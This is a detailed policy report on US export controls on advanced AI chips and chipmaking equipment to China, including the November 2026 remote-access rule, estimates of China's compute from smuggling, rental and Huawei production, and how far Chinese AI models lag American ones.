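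In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two more rules. The first, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), addressed the risk that a foundry would unknowingly make AI chips for a restricted company, as TSMC had done when dies it made for another Chinese designer ended up in Huawei's accelerators. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has approval or the chip meets certain conditions, such as having fewer than 30 billion transistors.

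The second was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It would also have limited how much computing power most other countries could import. The rule covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It would have made it much harder for Chinese companies to get computing power through third countries, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

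In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. The administration imposed the restriction by notifying Nvidia directly, without publishing a new TPP limit. A company can lose or regain a market within weeks this way, and outsiders may find it hard to tell exactly which chips the policy covers.

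The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then eased licensing for much faster chips. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell China chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second case by case. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, qualifies for this review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do not.

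Sellers must meet several conditions, including keeping supply adequate for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each batch, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of shipments to American users. China and Macau can therefore receive at most one third of the combined shipments.

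### Controls on chipmaking equipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts the machines China would need to make its own advanced chips. The October 2022 rule covered equipment for making logic chips at about 14 nanometres and below, and for advanced memory. It also barred American citizens and companies from supporting such production in China without a licence, which took experienced engineers away from Chinese fabs. BIS updated the list of restricted equipment in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and again in December 2024.

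American controls alone would leave large gaps, most obviously in lithography. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China, so Chinese fabs rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. These can still make 7-nanometre chips if the fab exposes the same layer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects. In 2023 the Netherlands also began to require licences for the best of these older machines, and Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

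Japan matters partly because Tokyo Electron competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research to sell equipment for etching and depositing layers on chips. If only the United States restricted sales, Chinese fabs could buy from Tokyo Electron instead, and the American companies would lose revenue without much effect on Chinese chip production. The United States and Japan can also limit servicing and spare parts, which the machines need throughout their lives.

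The December 2024 rule gave BIS a way to apply pressure by extending US jurisdiction to more equipment made abroad. It exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with comparable controls. Exempting them causes less diplomatic friction than enforcing American law on Dutch or Japanese companies, but it makes the controls only as strict as those of the most lenient government in the group.

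### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could apparently rent it abroad. The October 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly include computing power sold as a service. BIS had advised cloud companies that the export rules did not apply to such a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

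The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.

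BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes it as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. One dispute concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that US authorities suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that critics faulted the Commerce Department for not putting the company on the Entity List.

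Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, which is close to the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is correct for the B200, at 36,000 TPP each.

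The limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) is low for frontier AI. It is less than a thousandth of the computing power at Anthropic's two Amazon campuses in January 2026. WilmerHale notes that even the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order.

The limit covers only the computing power that restricted companies can use, so a very large data centre could still rent a few hundred H100s to a Chinese customer. As WilmerHale describes it, ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would together exceed the limit. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that pool resources over a network.

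The rule applies to data-centre operators as well as exporters. If an operator imported chips for permitted customers and later rents them to Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. This part of the rule does not exempt American-owned data centres abroad. Exporters must find out how a data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the operator will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use.

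According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre that serves an intermediary, such as a Singaporean company training a model for a Chinese one. BIS reviews applications case by case but has not explained how it will decide them.

An exporter does not need a licence if the data centre provides computing power only for recommender systems and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems may only rank, filter or suggest products and content, and the exemption excludes any that generate new content. It should help Chinese social media and shopping companies with customers abroad. A company that used the same chips to rank videos by day and train a chatbot at night would presumably not qualify.

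Data centre operators that already provided significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that it is unclear what happens to an operator that applies but gets no answer in time. BIS cannot easily remove chips already installed abroad, so its strongest threat is probably to withhold the next generation of chips.

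Some data centre operators may already have broken the older rule. BIS now says the rule always covered data centres where a restricted company used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. This raises the number of countries with such a requirement from about 40 to about 45. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Amazon or Microsoft could therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor, but would still need a licence to rent out more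 than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The United Arab Emirates keeps the better treatment it received in July 2026, under which BIS presumes approval for most shipments and certain approved companies need no licence.

The rule also removes some of the ways foundries and packaging companies could show that a chip was not a restricted AI chip. They need a licence to ship restricted AI chips anywhere if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Holland & Knight warn that this will immediately disrupt chip designers in Israel, because they cannot qualify as authorised and must already have BIS's approval.

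BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the repeal does not end US jurisdiction over chips from Taiwan. Shipments already under way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### China's response and Congress

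China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States on 17 November of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry made a similar threat the same day, but neither ministry said what it would do. China could respond with its own controls on minerals. Holland & Knight's 1 December description of the US rule mentions no changes since it took effect.

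BIS may also have exceeded its legal powers. Before issuing the rule, it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly let it require licences for remote use of controlled technology. WilmerHale argues that this support suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, said in June that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreign companies train models on controlled chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

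Congress has considered several other bills on AI chips:

- The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.
- The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate put it into its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version. The H200 policy contains a weaker form of the same idea.
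- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual chip sales, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again. The November rule does not depend on that deadline, but without a new law it would be easier to challenge and easier for a later administration to withdraw.

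### The case for and against the controls

Supporters of the controls mainly cite military risk. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips critical for military advantage. The November 2026 rule lists more specific dangers, including better weapons, coordinated cyber-attacks and disinformation. Because commercial models can serve these purposes too, BIS restricts ordinary companies as well as military suppliers. Supporters also see the United States and China as competing for leadership in AI. VOA reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the remote-access rule as protecting America's lead. On this view, allowing chip rental would defeat the purpose of banning sales, because a model trained in Malaysia is as useful in China as one trained domestically.

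Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly argued that the United States would benefit if his company sold more chips in China. Nvidia reasons that Chinese developers who use its chips stay with its CUDA software, while a ban gives customers and research money to Huawei. Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but the US government has partly accepted it. BIS justified the H200 policy as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Chinese officials object that Washington uses national security as a pretext to hold back Chinese technology companies.

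The disagreement is about what Chinese companies do when they cannot get Nvidia chips. Singh reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to train its next main model on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. This plan supports Nvidia's warning. But he also reports that other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's CUDA software for training, so switching is evidently difficult. Nvidia's argument is strongest if Huawei can increase production to meet the extra demand. The controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment are largely meant to prevent that, so the case for restricting Nvidia's sales depends in part on whether the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea keep HBM and the equipment out of China.

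## What the controls have done to China's compute and AI models

Export controls are the only form of conflict between the United States and China whose effect on AI compute can already be observed. Since October 2022, Chinese companies have officially been cut off from the best accelerators, while American companies have bought almost everything the factories could make. These four years of partial cut-off are a good guide to what would happen if the truce continues. They are less useful for predicting the effects of a full rupture, because China has been able to get around many of the restrictions.

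### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Six months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had put China's share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The two estimates of China's share differ mostly because they measure different things.

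The 5 per cent figure measures what Chinese companies own, wherever it is located. It covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that they bought openly, and leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese designers and rented compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented compute under the cloud company that owns it, so a cluster that a Chinese developer rents from an American provider counts as American. The 10 per cent figure, which Epoch AI derived from customs records and production data, measures compute located in China, including chips made there. It may also include some smuggled chips, because Chinese customs may record servers that are missing from the export statistics of the countries they left.

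By a rough calculation, these differences are large enough to explain the gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate that draws largely on Epoch AI's data, counts about 460,000 H100e of legal imports and 700,000 H100e of Huawei chips. Together they make up just under 6 per cent of a world total of 20 million H100e. Adding 200,000 H100e from other Chinese designers and Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggling brings the share to about 10 per cent. Epoch AI has since closed part of the gap by adding smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data on 30 April, according to its *Changelog*.

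Both figures leave out the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes it and estimates that they can use 2.8 million H100e, or 14 per cent of the world total.

| Source of compute | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
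| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement adds only limited support, because the analyst says this demand-side method involves much more guesswork.

China's supply grew quickly during 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million H100e in the autumn, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* offers a partial check, a count of 2,576.5 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) by the research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur. If these are 16-bit operations, they amount to about 2.6 million H100e, which is close to the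 Institute's total without rented and smuggled chips. If they are 8-bit operations, they amount to only half as many H100e, and the two counts don't match.

### Legal imports

Most of the AI chips that China has imported legally are ones Nvidia designed to fall just within the export rules at the time. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s in the year before BIS restricted those chips. They then bought almost 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, though that figure understates how useful H20s are for inference.

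Washington has considered licences for the H200 since January 2026. King, who studies remote access to American compute, mentions reports of a cap of 75,000 chips per customer. But Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China has in effect blocked the imports to push companies towards domestic chips. Many H200s are said to be waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing could therefore ease its companies' shortage fairly quickly by letting them in, so the current level of legal imports is a poor measure of what American policy allows.

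### How analysts estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the compute in China. Epoch AI estimated the flow in two ways, from chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains and from sales on the Chinese grey market.

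The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations that allege about 282,000 H100e went missing or were sent to China. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the difference as possibly smuggled, but allows that none of it may have been. It reduces the figure for each case to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. The median result is 530,000 H100e.

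Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend more on the assumed detection rate than on any single case. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 per cent of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates. The same evidence implies eight times as many chips at a detection rate of 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

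For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists' reports suggest there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and each could have sold from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who did not use a reseller, Epoch AI gets a median of 700,000 H100e.

Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values drawn from these ranges, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the first. The combined range is narrower than either estimate's own range, which would be right if their errors were independent. But the two estimates rely on some of the same press reports and may count some of the same chips, so the published range is probably too narrow.

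ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 H100e also provides little independent support, because both studies build on an earlier CNAS estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced the Supermicro case. Trade statistics are a better check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same price per unit of compute as in the Supermicro case, the gap of roughly $3 billion would correspond to about 170,000 H100e on this route alone. Estimates in the hundreds of thousands therefore look plausible, though the higher end of the range remains speculative.

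### Remote access

Rented compute is even harder to count, because cloud companies do not publish their customers' nationality. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives only a range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. The lower bound is the sum of reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably near it. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold since 2022 and subtracted the chips of companies that do not rent them out, sales to China, and capacity set aside for American AI developers. Chinese companies could in theory have rented all of the rest.

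The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides about 1 million H100e for late 2026, nearly a quarter of China's supply, and that smuggled chips provide another fifth. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access provides about a fifth, down from more than a third in its April estimate. The drop comes from a new estimation model, so it does not show that Chinese companies rented less compute.

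Rented chips matter more for frontier training than their share of total supply suggests. They are often Nvidia's newest and sit in large clusters, while smuggled and domestic chips are more scattered. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third when it counts only compute that could train the most advanced models. In April it had doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs, because they are far from China. Its later view is more convincing, since a developer can run an entire training job inside one foreign data centre and bring home only the finished model.

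The Institute for Progress had expected China to have 8.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million accessed remotely. The remote-access rule of November 2026 puts that forecast in doubt. If BIS enforced the rule fully and Chinese companies found no replacement, China would have about 6 million H100e at the end of 2027. Chinese compute would still grow from its current level, but the controls would slow that growth.

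### What limits Huawei

China's main alternative to American chips is Huawei's Ascend line. Epoch AI estimates from the company's roadmap that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Huawei's output in H100e will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, because it will make about a quarter as many chips and each is much slower.

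High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest constraint on China's AI compute. Before the controls of December 2024 took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, most of which probably went to Huawei. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has started to produce HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 output is usable.

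Huawei has responded by designing around the shortage. Half of its 2026 chips are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use memory similar to that in phones. This memory delivers data more slowly than HBM, so Huawei aims the chip at the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt and memory speed matters less. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM.

The manufacturing process limits the speed of each chip. Epoch AI judges that, without EUV machines, SMIC cannot exceed the transistor density of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei could make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a defect density that leaves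 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips working would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 are accordingly smaller than those in its predecessor.

Huawei also links many chips into single systems, and it plans to ship a system with 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. Chips far apart in such a system share connections and may have to wait for data. Huawei does not publish the measurements that would show how well the system works.

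Huawei's software further reduces the usable speed of its chips. CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Software is probably the easiest of these limits to overcome, because improving it requires no foreign machines and Chinese developers now have a strong reason to do so.

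To separate memory from chip speed, Epoch AI calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its lead in compute is about 200-fold. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Chinese memory makers will have cut the HBM lead to 11-fold, while Nvidia's faster chips will have raised its lead in compute per gigabyte to 9-fold. Nvidia's overall lead would then be about 100-fold in compute, but only 32-fold in memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running models.

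SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about die production. It estimates SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else with it. This is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, since dies without memory are not finished accelerators. But it suggests that Huawei's output could rise fast if CXMT solved its manufacturing problems or foreign HBM became available. The HBM controls may therefore be limiting Huawei more than the restrictions on logic chipmaking.

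Analysts can underestimate Huawei's production and still be right about how far it trails Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which was meant to be a very high figure, at double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. But the Council had calculated that even this would give Huawei only 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved.

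### The Horinger data centre

Production estimates depend on many assumptions, but analysts can observe a large data centre from space. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia through satellite images. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI counts a building as running when the fans on its cooling towers are turning, and infers its power from the cooling equipment. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100e. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

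Horinger shows that Huawei can build and operate a large cluster, but it is weaker evidence of self-sufficiency. Epoch AI believes it contains Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and many 910Cs have dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea. A building that Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028 should use the newer Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI's projections imply that the building will add 135 megawatts but only about 37,000 H100e, or roughly 270 per megawatt, compared with 480 in the existing buildings. Part of the drop may come from how Epoch AI converts older chips that lack an 8-bit mode into H100e. Even so, replacing foreign parts with Chinese ones seems to have somewhat reduced the performance of Huawei's chips.

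China has enough buildings and electricity to run many more chips. SemiAnalysis counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the country, second only to the United States, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The same article reports that Goldman Sachs found customers are filling new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both imported and domestic chips are scarce. Goldman also estimates that Chinese chips deliver 10 to 30 per cent as much compute per watt as imported ones and require two to four times as much capital for the same compute.

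### How far Chinese models lag

Chinese models have stayed much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. The best of them score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Institute for Progress gives the same lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These three estimates are probably not independent, since the Institute based its analysis on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

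Other measures show a smaller or larger lag. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The percentage means little on Arena's scale, but the gap was 39 points, which means that users would prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons. By contrast, a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly worse than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

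The lag in test scores also doesn't reflect all the effects of scarce compute, because a Chinese company can be six months behind in capability and much further behind in how many people it can serve. In 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that the restrictions had hurt most when companies tried to serve their models to users. Moonshot apologised for how slow its Kimi K2 was, and DeepSeek delayed a launch to avoid similar problems.

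Most of these models depended on American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that over 90 per cent of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared only in January 2024. ChinaTalk cites a more recent analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. If he is right, those developers must have rented or smuggled the chips, because they could not have bought them legally in China.

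It is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, its main model of 2026. The company's failure with R2, and its plan to train its next main model on the Ascend 950 in 2027, suggest that it still trained V4 at least partly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek is moving its software from CUDA to CANN, but on its own this is weak evidence that it trained V4 on Ascend chips, because a company can run a model on Ascend chips after training it on others.

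### Why the lag is not longer

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much compute for training as China, compared with seven times as much in Epoch AI's location data. One likely reason for the difference is that Chinese companies need a larger share of their chips to serve users. According to Heffernan's summary, the Institute calculated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half. Distillation would then explain the whole difference between the expected lead and the observed lead of six and a half months.

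Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It can save a developer much of the compute and experimentation that went into the original. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

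The Institute's numbers make its explanation look more certain than it is. Analysts can compare compute and test scores, but only the developers know how much distilled data they used and what it contributed. If the Institute estimated the effect of distillation by subtracting the observed lag from the expected one, its estimate also includes everything else Chinese developers do well.

Efficiency and talent are the obvious possible explanations for China's AI progress under the controls. DeepSeek claimed that it spent $6 million training the model that made it famous in early 2025, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Scarce compute gave Chinese engineers a reason to look for such savings. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more of them now stay there. But American companies can adopt any efficient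 method that Chinese companies publish, so efficiency better explains short catch-ups than a lasting advantage.

A shortage of money may explain part of the remaining lag. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, told the House committee on China that Chinese developers lack compute because of both the controls and limited capital. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with Microsoft's spending of about $80 billion in 2025.

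Events since November 2026 support the view that compute matters. Reuters has reported that Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 that month but might not do so until the first quarter of 2027 or later because of the remote-access rule. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Lin relays both reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Tencent's president has also told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. These companies might exaggerate to encourage Washington to relax the rule or to excuse their own delays, but admitting delays also makes them less attractive to investors.

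### Have the controls made China more self-sufficient?

Nvidia and other critics of the controls argue that banning American chips helps Huawei by sending it customers and money. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China around 2025, measured by the chips' rated speed. Goldman expects Chinese designs to account for over half of the AI chips shipped in the country in 2026, and Huawei's output should nearly double that year from 800,000 chips in 2025. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expected to increase the wafers it uses for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

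Some of this growth depended on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, about two thirds of Huawei's chips in 2026 could use Chinese memory, but these made up only about 57 per cent of the total computing power because the chips with foreign HBM are faster. Chinese chipmakers also gained a larger share of their home market partly because Nvidia was absent. The Institute for Progress estimates that American-designed chips, including smuggled and rented ones, will still provide about 65 per cent of the compute available to China in 2027.

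The Institute for Progress also answers the critics by arguing that Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has, so extra customers cannot raise its output much, and that Beijing would protect Huawei's market even if Washington allowed sales. China's refusal to import the H200 supports the second argument, although it may itself be a reaction to the controls. Washington had cut off the H20 overnight, which gave China good reason to avoid depending on the H200. However, China's desire for self-sufficiency predates the controls, as it set up its first national chip fund in 2014.

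Judging by output data so far, the controls have increased Chinese companies' motivation to replace American chips more than their ability to do so. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people who see China catching up often mistake its ambitions for achievements. It is easy to make that mistake with Huawei's roadmap.

The critics could still be right in the 2030s. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in an optimistic case where Chinese memory makers expand HBM production 18-fold between 2026 and 2030. That would be at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about three to four times all the compute that Chinese companies can use today. Much of Huawei's output would also be beyond the reach of American controls.

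### Why there is no clean counterfactual

Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls. Comparing China before and after October 2022 does not help much, because ChatGPT appeared the following month and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. There is also no similar, unrestricted country to compare it with. Chinese companies anticipated new rules and bought chips early, so a restriction could increase imports before it reduced them.

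American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025. The gap in compute, at about seven to one, is no larger than the gap in investment. But the controls are partly responsible for the gap in investment, because companies that cannot get chips have less reason to build data centres. The comparison therefore does not show that the controls made no difference.

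The controls have also changed too often for anyone to isolate the effect of a single rule. For example, the US stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, and press reports suggest that smugglers brought over $1 billion of other chips into the country in the next three months. The US then lifted the ban, but China restricted the chip. Both governments therefore contributed to the fall in legal sales during 2025, and smuggling made up for part of it.

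The remote-access rule took effect on a known date and covers a large source of compute, so it might have been a better test if American developers had not strengthened their defences against distillation the same autumn. Chan expects those defences to slow updates to existing models first, while the loss of rented compute should mainly delay the large training runs needed for new models. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag of Chinese models might grow to nine months in 2027. If it does, the timing of the delays may be the best clue to which measure was responsible.

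## Supply shocks that have already hit chipmaking

The American controls cut China off from finished chips and the machines to make them. Elsewhere, wars, trade disputes and earthquakes have interrupted supplies of the energy, materials and parts that chip plants need. None of these shocks was nearly as severe as losing Taiwan's chip production would be, but they are the best direct evidence of how long chipmakers' inventories last and how quickly companies find other suppliers.

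### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, so Qatar could no longer export most of its liquefied natural gas (LNG). LNG exports from the seven countries that depend on the strait were 95 per cent lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to International Trade Centre figures in Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026).

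Taiwan imports about 97 per cent of its energy. In mid-March, Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* reported that the Middle East supplied 37 per cent of the fuel for Taiwan's power grid and that the island had only 11 days of LNG in reserve. The 37 per cent probably refers to LNG alone, since Taiwan also burns a lot of coal. LNG generates nearly half of Taiwan's electricity, so Middle Eastern LNG would have generated a little under a fifth.

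Taiwan's gas reserve would last 11 days if every delivery stopped, but gas from Australia, the United States and other suppliers could still reach Taiwan. If consumption had stayed the same and nobody had replaced the Gulf cargoes, the reserve would have covered the missing 37 per cent for about 30 days (11 divided by 0.37). The article's headline, which warned that the closure was "days away from crippling" Taiwan's chip industry, was therefore too pessimistic.

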